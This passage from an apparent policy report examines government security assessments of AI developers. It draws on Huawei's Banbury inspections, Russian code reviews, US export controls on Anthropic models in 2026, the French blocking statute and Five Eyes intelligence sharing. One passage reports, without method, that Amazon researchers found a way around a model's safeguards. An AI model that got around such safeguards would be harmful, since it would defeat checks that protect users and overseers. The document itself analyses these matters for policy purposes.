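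The inspections may also have helped Huawei's critics abroad. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the American law firm Skadden wrote that the technical detail from the board supported the concerns of US officials. American sanctions then made the inspections harder. The centre was part of Huawei's British company, which the United States had also listed, so it had trouble getting some testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company that was not on the list.

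### Russia's source code reviews

When Russia reviewed foreign technology, Western companies feared the inspecting government itself. Reuters reported in June 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and McAfee had let Russia review source code for some of their products. Russia demanded reviews of security software, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, and of products that used encryption. It wanted to check that foreign spies had not hidden backdoors in the products, and companies that refused risked losing access to the Russian market.

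The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was one of the agencies involved. Reuters counted 28 FSB reviews in three years, compared with 13 between 1996 and 2013. In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers over the theft of data from Yahoo, so a company that opened its code to the FSB was helping an agency whose officers were accused of hacking an American firm.

Companies usually kept the code in a secure room where reviewers could read it but not copy or change it. Symantec, which makes security software, decided that this was not enough and stopped cooperating. It thought one of the laboratories was too close to the Russian government, and it judged its customers' security more important than extra sales in Russia. Its chief executive later told Reuters that he knew of no attack resulting from a review.

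In October 2017 Reuters reported that HPE had let a Russian company, Echelon, examine the source code of its ArcSight software on behalf of a Russian defence agency. HPE wanted approval to sell ArcSight to Russian public bodies. The Pentagon also used the software to warn its analysts of attacks on military networks, and former American intelligence officials told Reuters that a flaw in it could help an attacker get past those analysts unnoticed.

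HPE said that it supervised the review at one of its own sites outside Russia and that no code left the building. Echelon's head told Reuters that he had to report flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had used the review to attack the Pentagon. The review was still a risk, because a reviewer can remember a flaw without copying any code.

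The Pentagon's network agency said HPE had not told it about the review, and the contracts did not require HPE to. American officials had warned companies about the risk, but generally had no power to stop a review unless the technology had restricted military uses or the review broke sanctions. HPE had meanwhile sold ArcSight to Micro Focus, a British company, which said it would restrict reviews by high-risk governments.

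### The American disclosure law

Congress responded in section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. The section bars the Pentagon from using newly bought information technology, cybersecurity products or weapons systems unless the supplier discloses certain foreign reviews of its code. The duty covers reviews in the five years before the act and at any time after it.

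For software developed specially for the Pentagon, suppliers must disclose a review by any foreign government. For other products the Pentagon uses, they must disclose reviews by governments on a list of countries that threaten American cybersecurity. They must also disclose any obligation to show a foreign government the code in order to sell to it. If the defence secretary decides that a disclosure reveals a risk, the department must reduce that risk, for example by adding conditions to the contract. The law exempts open-source software.

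The act does not forbid foreign reviews, and this section of it covers only the Pentagon's suppliers. It was also slow to take effect, because the Pentagon did not propose a rule to put these duties into contracts until November 2024. But a supplier that lets Russia review its code now has to consider the effect on its American business.

The law could affect AI developers that sell to the Pentagon. If Britain reviewed the code of an American lab's commercial model under a voluntary agreement, the lab would probably have nothing to disclose, because Britain is unlikely to be on the list. If British officials made a code review a condition of buying the model, the lab would have to tell the Pentagon. Neither rule clearly covers a simulated attack in which nobody reads source code, even though such an attack could reveal more about the lab's weaknesses.

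### Lessons for assessing AI developers

The Huawei inspectors could show that equipment had flaws but not that it was safe. Assessors who tried and failed to break into an AI developer's systems would be left with the same doubt. They would also face a version of the matching problem. They could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the file they inspected was the model in use, but they could not prove that a researcher had no other copy on a laptop.

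Britain would also need many more inspectors. The Banbury centre had 38 staff in 2018 and worked on one company's products. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications and made 12 job offers. Nine people accepted, but one of those hires fell through. AI tools can now do much of the searching for flaws in code, so a future team might need fewer specialists, but it would still need people with security clearances to interpret the results and test the security of staff and buildings.

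The centre's staffing arrangement might suit Google DeepMind's London office. Google could employ a small team of British-vetted engineers who would report their findings to Google and the NCSC at the same time. They would have the same access as other employees, and Google would not have to admit GCHQ officers to its network. Google should not control their bonuses, and someone outside the company should check that its managers are not steering their work.

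ArcSight was not the only case in which one government's assessment could create risks for others. The Banbury centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected British phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national importance, it could delay giving Huawei full details so that Britain could protect its own networks, and it did so in 2019. Phone companies abroad with the same equipment would have had to wait longer for a repair. If British assessors found a serious flaw in Google's cloud systems, they might be tempted to delay giving Google the details, which would leave American hospitals exposed for longer. A duty to report every flaw to the developer at once would rule out such delays.

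A third country can also weaken an inspection arrangement between a government and a foreign company. Britain and Huawei had run an agreed inspection system for almost a decade before American rules on chips made its assurances much less useful. France and Mistral could face a similar problem if the United States restricted the chips or cloud services that Mistral used. The company might have to move its models to unfamiliar systems, and ANSSI would then have to repeat parts of its assessment.

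### Where the comparison breaks down

Huawei accepted the Banbury centre because it wanted to sell equipment to British phone companies, and Britain could block those sales. Britain could make security assessments a condition of government contracts with an American AI developer, but the developer might give up those contracts rather than expose its whole network.

The inspectors looked for flaws in Huawei's products that could harm British phone users. They did not test whether a thief could steal the company's designs, and the oversight board had no authority over its operations elsewhere. The closest they came to such a test was at a board meeting in Shanghai in June 2018. NCSC officials chose OpenSSL as an example, and Huawei's engineers searched a live development database to show which versions its products could use. The search found an unmanageable number. The exercise shows that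 a company may open some internal systems to foreign officials when its sales depend on their trust. But the officials were checking software quality and did not try to break in.

An AI developer has a stronger reason than Huawei had to want a thorough assessment, because theft of its weights would harm the company. It also has more to fear from a leak of the results than Huawei, which showed British inspectors only the code of equipment that its customers already owned.

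The inspectors in Banbury were also checking a company that their own government distrusted. With an AI developer, the company is more likely to distrust the government inspecting it, as Western companies distrusted Russia's. Britain is a much safer inspector for an American company than Russia, but intelligence agencies in democracies also exploit foreign companies' products. In 2014, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden showing that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to spy through the equipment Huawei sold abroad. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the Banbury centre for this purpose.

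## What one government can stop another's assessors from seeing

American chip sanctions undermined Britain's inspections of Huawei, although Washington did not order the inspections to stop. The United States could act more directly with an American-owned AI developer, because its export law lets officials require a licence before a company shows certain technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The order concerned use of the models, not an assessment of Anthropic's own defences, but the same law would apply to a foreign assessor.

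### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to the extract in News Times (2026), the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. US citizens and permanent residents were exempt, but Anthropic's other employees were not, even if they worked in California. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

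Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

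Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

AISI had tested both models before their launch, so the letter did not stop that work. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide, and she did not mention special access for AISI. As a foreign government body, AISI fell under the licence requirement, so it almost certainly could not test the released models further while the controls lasted. It may have kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names two American companies, Dragos and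 Cisco, that kept the preview, while the EU's agency ENISA lost its access. Ministers do not appear to have said publicly whether AISI kept its access.

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables it for everyone | Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | Listed American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff no longer need a licence |
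| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available to the public worldwide | Still restricted; Anthropic and the government discuss adding international partners |

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the dates for the final stage. In return, according to DW, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Any later British test of an Anthropic model therefore depends partly on whether Commerce thinks the company has kept its promises under an agreement that does not include Britain.

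### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this one as unprecedented in breadth.

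The letter rested on two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce block exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign spies. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in every country.

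Critics also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export control bureau had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless finds the government's case plausible. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, and a model's answer might qualify if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never identified such answers.

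On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 statute requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. That left the legal question open, and a company that receives a similar letter would probably obey it before disputing it.

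These objections are stronger for model testers than for security assessors. A tester who queries Fable 5 sees only its replies. A security assessor might read source code or gain access to the model weights, and even the critics accept that export law can apply to that access.

### The deemed export rule

If a Google engineer in California shows a file of controlled technology to a British visitor, American law treats that as an export to Britain, just as if Google had sent the file to London. This is called a deemed export, and the rule covers technology and source code. British officials therefore could not avoid export controls by flying to California to read a file. The rule also applies to private assessors, so an American audit firm would have to check each tester's nationality before giving out controlled material.

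A deemed export happens only when a company "releases" the technology, meaning that the foreigner learns it. In a 2016 rule, the export control bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that the mere possibility of access is not one. An inspector who checks the locks on a server room has therefore not received the model weights stored inside, and a tester who reaches the folder containing the weights but goes no further probably has not either.

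Most technology also needs no licence for an allied country. The American rules put ordinary commercial information in a residual class that companies can send to Britain or France freely unless they know of a prohibited use or user. In 2024 the United States dropped many of the remaining licence requirements for Britain and Australia as part of their defence partnership. The answer for an assessor depends on what the assessor sees:

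- **Model weights.** Rozenshtein calls these the cleanest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. In early December 2026, however, the United States was not enforcing any general control on weights, so a licence would be necessary only if Commerce sent the developer a letter or revived its old rule. An assessor can also avoid the problem by stopping at a dummy file.
- **Source code.** The deemed export rule names it explicitly, but a licence is necessary only for code on the control list. Code that performs strong encryption is on the list, with wide exceptions for allies. Ordinary training code usually is not, however valuable it may be to a competitor. A developer would need to sort its code before a British or French team read it.
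- **Network diagrams.** These show how a company has connected its computers, which is rarely information that someone needs to develop or make a controlled product. A diagram is therefore unlikely to need a licence for Britain or France. A drawing of the inside of an advanced chip would be a different matter.
- **A list of unpatched flaws.** Since 2022 American rules have controlled some tools for breaking into computers and the technology for developing them. They exempt the reporting of a flaw to people responsible for fixing it. A plain list is probably uncontrolled, while a working program that exploits one of the flaws might need a licence or an exception.

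Export law therefore does little to protect the diagrams and lists of flaws that would help an intruder most. Its purpose is to keep foreigners from acquiring American technology, and a description of one company's weak points is not technology in that sense. The ordinary control list would be a poor tool if the US government wanted to stop Google from giving British assessors such a description.

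In principle, an "is informed" letter could fill the gap. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers "any item subject to" the export rules, which includes most unpublished American technology, even in the residual class. But officials would have to argue that a network diagram held by Britain's NCSC was at unacceptable risk of reaching Chinese or Russian military intelligence. That case would be weak against a close ally, though stronger if the agency had recently suffered a serious breach. Because these letters are private, British officials might learn only that Google had postponed the test.

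### Controls on model weights

The United States has had a specific control on weights, at least on paper. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main purpose was to limit exports of advanced chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless anyone could download the weights. Companies based in 18 allied countries, including Britain and France, had a broad exception.

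Companies were due to start complying in May 2025. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown and a speaker on ChinaTalk say the administration was not enforcing it. The difference matters to a foreign assessor because a government can resume enforcing a rule faster than it can write a new one.

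The 2025 rule was much milder than the June letter because it had an exception for allies. Under a rule like that, a British company could normally have received weights from an American one, and Google could probably have kept working with its London staff. The June letter had no such exception, and Commerce took two weeks to lift the restriction on Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that a strict control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

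### Google DeepMind's staff

A letter as broad as Lutnick's would do more damage at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, since so many of the people who build Google's models are not American. Researchers in London or California who were neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States would need a licence to work with the covered model. The rules also apply to American technology abroad, and showing it to a French researcher in London can count as an export to France.

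The letter also covered transfers within a foreign country. On those terms, Google would need an American licence to move a model from its London office to AISI, in the same city. That could hold even if Google's London staff had created part of the model, because American rules can cover foreign products that contain more than a small share of controlled American technology. Working out the American share of a model that two teams had trained together would be very difficult.

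Britain might be able to respond to an American order blocking British assessors by using the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. Ministers have rarely used it. If they did so here, Google would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. It would probably follow the American order, because its parent company, most of its revenue and its main computing sites would still be subject to American law. The Act would therefore be more useful as a bargaining tool in talks between the two governments.

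### If an American agency assessed Mistral

The French parliament passed a "blocking statute" in 1968 and strengthened it in 1980, mainly to stop American courts and regulators from demanding documents directly from French firms. It forbids French citizens and residents, and the staff of any company with a base in France, to give foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. A separate article prohibits gathering evidence for foreign legal proceedings except through channels that treaties provide.

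If CAISI or the NSA asked to assess Mistral's defences, Mistral's consent would not be enough. The ban on sharing sensitive information applies even when the company is willing and the foreign authority has no legal case under way. Mistral's network diagrams and list of unpatched flaws would be technical information, and a French prosecutor could easily argue that giving them to a foreign intelligence service harmed national security.

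Mistral would have to report the request to SISSE, the economic security office in the French economy ministry. Under a 2022 decree, SISSE has a month to advise whether the statute applies. It could, for example, object to Mistral sharing the network diagrams but let it discuss its general security policies. The statute also covers the Paris staff of American developers, so a researcher at Google's Paris office who described its security to American officials might in theory need the same advice. The ban on informing public authorities would not cover giving information to a private American assessor unless the assessor was collecting it for a public authority.

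The statute is weak as a criminal law. An individual risks six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of up to €90,000. French courts are known to have convicted only one person under it, in a case that ended in 2007. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. Mistral would still have good reason to comply, because the French state is a customer and, through its investment bank, a shareholder.

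The EU's export rules add relatively few restrictions. The 2021 dual-use regulation requires authorisation to send listed technology with both civilian and military uses out of the EU, including by email. The 2025 list did not name model weights. Like the US rules, it covered some technology for developing hacking tools, with an exemption for reporting flaws, because both took those controls from the same international agreement. A general authorisation lets companies send most listed items to the United States and Britain after registering.

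The regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, so an American inspector could read a listed document in Mistral's Paris office without an export taking place, though emailing it to Washington would be an export. Member states can add items for reasons of public security. France did so in 2024 for technology related to quantum computers and advanced chips, and could add model weights in the same way. But any secret that Mistral told an American agency in Paris would be easier to protect under the blocking statute than under export law.

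### Requests without legal force

The White House has also influenced access to a model without issuing an order. In May 2026 Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a small group of mainly American companies and government agencies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) linked the exclusion of European bodies to White House concerns about sharing the model more widely. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would widen access anyway, and it offered Mythos to the EU after weeks of negotiations. The export order took that access away within days.

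At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of trusted partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Kessler's evidence to Congress helps explain how both accounts could be true. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

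In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) before release, because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes the aim as having an American review come first. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, the Telegraph reported, and developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

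All of these requests concerned models, but they are still the best available evidence of how Washington might treat a foreign assessment of a developer's defences, and they suggest that it would expect a say in it. The September request lasted only a few weeks. A delay of that length would be a nuisance in model testing but could ruin a simulated attack, because word of the plan might reach the defenders and the testers' list of weaknesses would go out of date.

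There was one reasonable argument for the request. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government systems, American defenders need time to repair them before anyone else uses the model. That argument does not apply to a British test of Google's London office, because the findings would concern Google's own systems and go to Google. Washington could more plausibly object that British testers might learn how to reach the weights. In response, Britain could agree to stop at a dummy file and let American officials see the test plan.

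### How far the company's consent is enough

Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, Google's consent would probably be enough for British assessors to read its security policies, interview its London staff, test the office and see a list of flaws awaiting repair. Google could give them most of that without an American licence, though it would need to screen source code first and should keep real weights out of the test. Its consent would no longer be enough if the Commerce Department sent a letter, which can take effect the day it arrives, as the June episode showed.

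Google could reduce that risk by asking the export control bureau for a written opinion before the test began. The answer would take weeks, but a refusal at that stage would do less harm than an order that arrived while British testers were inside the network. Britain would also do better to ask for a standing exception covering named assessors and agreed kinds of information. In June it asked for an exemption after the order was in force, when it had little to offer in return.

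An American agency assessing Mistral would need the French government's agreement from the start. France could approve the release of some information and refuse the rest, and Mistral could not lawfully volunteer what the government had withheld.

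## Five Eyes intelligence sharing and a developer's consent

Google can decide whether to admit British assessors, but it has much less say over where their findings go. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, and the signals intelligence agencies of the five countries give each other most of what they collect. A developer that agrees to a test by one of these states may therefore be agreeing to share the results with the others. The evidence for this sharing comes from agreements, leaked documents and court cases about intercepted communications. None of it concerns the defences of AI developers, and there is no public record of the agencies exchanging the results of an AI developer's security assessment.

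### What the partners share by default

The partnership grew out of an agreement that Britain and the United States made in March 1946. Its current text is secret, and the best public version is a mid-1950s revision that the American government declassified as the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010). In it, the two countries promise to exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications, including collecting messages, breaking codes, and learning how foreign communications organisations operate and what equipment they use. An appendix requires each side to hand over its raw messages, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request".

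Either country can ask to withhold a product, but the other has to agree. A country may withhold a method or technique without its partner's agreement when its "special interests" require it, provided that it tells its partner and describes what it is withholding well enough to show why it matters.

On a plain reading, a security finding about Google falls outside this exchange. The agreement defines communications intelligence as what the agencies get by intercepting and studying foreign communications, and its definition of "foreign" leaves out the United States and the Commonwealth. If the NCSC tested Google's London office with Google's consent, its findings would not come from intercepted or foreign communications.

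The agreement might cover a flaw that the testers found along the way. If the flaw were in a network switch that foreign governments also used, GCHQ could exploit it to intercept their messages. It would then look much more like a method or technique, which the agreement covers. Britain could keep the report on Google to itself and still have reason to tell the NSA about the flaw, even though it was the most valuable thing in the report.

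### Who controls information after it is shared

Under originator control, a state that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the state that supplied it. The public rarely sees the wording of such rules, but Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes one example, the 1961 agreement under which Britain and the United States protect each other's classified information. The campaign group obtained the agreement by suing the American government. In an exchange of letters, each country promised not to release information it received to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the supplier did, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect private rights such as patents and trade secrets.

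These promises would give Google some protection. If Britain sent the NSA a classified note about Google's London office to help American officials protect the company, the NSA could not forward the note to Australia without asking Britain. It also could not use the note to break into Google. But the NSA would owe these duties to Britain, so Google could not refuse consent and probably would not know that the note existed. Britain could complain about a breach only if it found out.

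Sharing information about people can put them in danger. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada gave the United States inaccurate intelligence about him, and American officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A security assessment can also produce suspicions about individuals, such as an engineer who seems too friendly with a foreign diplomat. If a suspicion proved wrong, the assessor would have to correct it with every agency that had received it.

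Originator control can also keep information from the people who supervise the agencies, because some governments treat oversight bodies as third parties. If the NSA tested Google and told GCHQ the result, Parliament's intelligence committee might need American permission to read it.

### Why it matters which British agency holds the finding

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose functions include both protecting networks and breaking into them. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets an intelligence service use information it obtained for one function in carrying out any other. When the NCSC finds a weakness at Google, an intelligence agency therefore already has that information, without anyone deciding to share it.

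GCHQ's director must ensure that the agency discloses information only as far as its functions or criminal proceedings require. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2014) noted that this limit applies equally to disclosures to foreign agencies, and that "information" is a very broad term in these laws. A list of unpatched servers therefore counts as GCHQ's information just as an intercepted email does, even if it is not considered intelligence.

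AISI is a civilian body, so its findings are initially held outside the intelligence agencies and the UKUSA agreement does not cover them. An official would have to choose to pass them on, but the 2008 Act makes that easy. Under the Act, a person can give the intelligence services information for use in any of their functions without breaching a duty of confidence. According to HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, an internal manual of the British tax authority, staff can hand over what a service requests once it gives "a basic explanation" of why it needs the information. Tax officials work under strict confidentiality rules, so a promise of confidentiality from AISI would probably not be a stronger barrier.

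AISI's staff also have personal ties to GCHQ. The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. That research concerns models, but AISI could use the same contacts to share a security finding. A former GCHQ official has no general duty to report back to the agency but would know whom to contact there. Involving AISI gives a developer one more point at which an official could refuse to share a finding, but it does not guarantee that anyone will refuse.

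### Partners may collect on each other's companies

An ally could also learn about a developer by spying on it, which no confidentiality clause with the assessor would prevent. In November 2013 newspapers published extracts from a draft NSA directive of January 2005, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The extracts describe a shared understanding that Britain and the United States will not target each other's citizens, though each country "reserved the right" to do so alone when its interests required (NSA, 2013).

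The draft allowed the NSA to target people and communications systems in the other Five Eyes countries. It could do this with the partner's cooperation, or without it if the partner had refused or if asking would harm American interests. Without that cooperation, the NSA's head of signals intelligence had to approve a written justification, and the results had to stay in channels closed to foreigners.

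The New York Times' *United States Can Spy on Britons Despite Pact, N.S.A. Memo Says* (2013) reported that the NSA would not say whether the draft memo had become policy or whether the agency had ever spied on Britain without consent. A former senior intelligence official expected such operations to be very rare, because discovery would damage the relationship. The draft is good evidence that NSA officials wanted the option, but it does not show that they used it.

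There is firmer evidence of a change that British officials approved. The Irish Times' *Secret deal was made to allow NSA store personal data on Britons* describes a 2007 memo that let NSA analysts keep and study British mobile numbers, email addresses and internet addresses that they had collected incidentally. Previously they could keep only landline numbers. The people affected learned of the change six years later. A developer in London would have to consider that the two governments might secretly relax a protection it relied on.

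Official denials of a no-spy agreement did not rule out informal understandings. When a reporter asked President Obama in February 2014 whether France might get the same "no-spy agreement" as Britain, he replied that the United States had no such agreement with any country, according to CBS News. Deeks (2014), in *No "No Spy" Agreements?*, had found none in the declassified UKUSA text. She also quotes a presidential review group, which said that the United States had informal understandings on the subject with a very small number of governments. Canada's government had written of a "long-standing convention" against targeting each other's communications. The partners probably refrain from spying on each other most of the time, but a partner that stopped would break no published agreement.

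### Which company an agency would be spying on

The rules also depend on where each part of a company was incorporated. The NSA's *USSID SP0018* (2013), the agency's main directive on privacy, sets procedures to protect the constitutional rights of US persons. American rules count a company as a US person if it was incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Under the Defense Department's intelligence rules, which bind the NSA, a subsidiary incorporated abroad does not count as a US person, even if an American company wholly owns it.

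Google LLC is therefore a US person, while the English company that Google bought in 2014 is not. The NSA could study the English company under looser rules, but it would soon come across messages to colleagues in California and from American citizens working in London, all of whom the stricter rules protect. The distinction could also affect how the NSA handles a British report, since an official would have more freedom to keep and circulate the part about the English company than the part about Google's worldwide login system.

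Under British law, GCHQ may act in the interests of Britain's economic well-being, as well as for national security and against serious crime, but the economic ground covers only the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands. On that ground, GCHQ could gather intelligence on Google LLC but not on its English subsidiary. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant to intercept messages on economic grounds must also be relevant to national security. That would be a weak safeguard for an AI developer, since ministers could easily argue that frontier AI affects both the economy and national security.

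The economic purpose does not mean that GCHQ steals designs for British companies. The old UKUSA text bars either country from giving information derived from communications intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other country consents. If GCHQ learned something about Google's training methods from intercepted messages, it would need American consent before telling the companies planning a sovereign British model. The rule would not cover what the NCSC's testers learned at Google's invitation, so Google would need a separate promise covering that information.

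### What the courts decided about foreign intelligence

After Snowden's leaks, the campaign groups Liberty, Privacy International and Amnesty International, among others, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. They feared GCHQ was using the NSA to get private messages without the safeguards British law required when GCHQ intercepted messages itself. Parliament's intelligence committee had already investigated and called the allegation that GCHQ had circumvented the law unfounded. It said a minister had signed an interception warrant in every case where GCHQ had asked the Americans for information.

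In December 2014 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the sharing arrangements were lawful. But the government had revealed some of its internal rules during the case, and the tribunal still had to decide whether the arrangements had been lawful before then. Its order declared that they had breached human rights law until those disclosures and complied with it afterwards (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2015). Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others* reports that this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its 15 years.

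Some of the campaigners went on to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the court said that states could not avoid their duties under the European Convention on Human Rights by asking a country outside it for intercepted messages. Such requests needed a basis in accessible domestic law, and the court also called for independent supervision. By 12 votes to 5, the judges held that Britain's rules for requesting and receiving this material met the standard, but they found violations in Britain's own bulk interception (European Court of Human Rights, *UK surveillance regime*, 2021).

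Neither judgment gives a developer much control over a security finding. Both concerned intercepted communications, whereas an assessor who tests Google's network by invitation intercepts nothing unlawfully. If GCHQ asked the NSA to read the emails of Google's London staff, those staff could complain to the tribunal with some prospect of a hearing. Google would find it much harder to argue that GCHQ had breached the company's rights by sending the NSA a test report that Google had agreed to let GCHQ write.

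The Liberty ruling is still useful because it held the earlier arrangements unlawful on the grounds that the public could not know the rules. Britain could publish its rules on sharing assessment findings before it tests any developer. Google would then know what it was consenting to, and the government would be less vulnerable to a legal challenge.

### When an agency keeps a flaw for itself

GCHQ keeps some of the flaws it finds secret so that it can use them. It announced its procedure for choosing them in the National Cyber Security Centre's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*. Here an "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about. According to *The Equities Process*, published by IPCO, the office of the judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, GCHQ weighs the harm a flaw could do to Britain and its allies against the intelligence the flaw might yield.

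A technical panel considers the flaw first, then a more senior board and, in disputed or important cases, the head of the NCSC. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears. An AI developer could train a new model and copy the weights to new servers before officials reconsider the flaw that exposed them.

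In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, welcomed the publication but objected that the people deciding which flaws to disclose came almost entirely from the intelligence community. The NCSC's answer, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, was that intelligence agencies would hunt for flaws whether or not the NCSC was part of GCHQ, and that from outside it would have less influence over which ones they kept secret. This is a fair defence of how Britain handles flaws that its spies discover for themselves, but it is less convincing for flaws that GCHQ finds because a company let it test its systems, since GCHQ might never have found them otherwise.

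The published process appears to have no separate provision for that situation. Sharing can also weaken the review. The American government has a similar procedure, but its 2017 charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners. If Britain gave the NSA a flaw on condition that it stayed secret, American officials might never formally consider whether to warn the maker.

### If the NCSC found a flaw at Google DeepMind

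Suppose the NCSC tests Google DeepMind's London office with Google's consent. Its testers find a previously unknown flaw in the gateway that staff use to connect from home. Another company makes the gateway, and thousands of organisations use it, including hospitals in Canada and several foreign ministries. The NCSC now has a report on Google's exposure and knows of a flaw that would also work against many other organisations.

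The table compares what would happen with no clause on sharing, with a clause barring GCHQ from passing on the findings, and with that clause plus an exception for threats to life or national security.

| Who might learn | No clause | Clause against passing findings on | Exception applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own exposure, but perhaps not the details of the flaw | The same, unless the clause also requires full disclosure | The same |
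| The rest of GCHQ | Everything | Everything, unless the clause also restricts use inside GCHQ | Everything |
| The NSA | Whatever GCHQ thinks it necessary to share | Nothing, if Britain keeps its promise | Whatever the threat justifies |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | The same, from GCHQ directly or from the NSA with British consent | Nothing, if Britain keeps its promise | Whatever the threat justifies |
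| The gateway's maker | The flaw, if GCHQ decides to release it | Nothing without Google's agreement | The flaw, if officials think a repair is urgent |

Without a clause, Google would probably be safer within days, because the NCSC could tell it to replace the gateway. GCHQ could do that without explaining the flaw, and might then use the flaw against the foreign ministries. The report might also go to Washington. Google could tolerate that, since the US government is its home government and can already demand a great deal from it. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic might be less willing to accept a British test of its London office, because the results could reach the NSA even if Anthropic had refused an American test.

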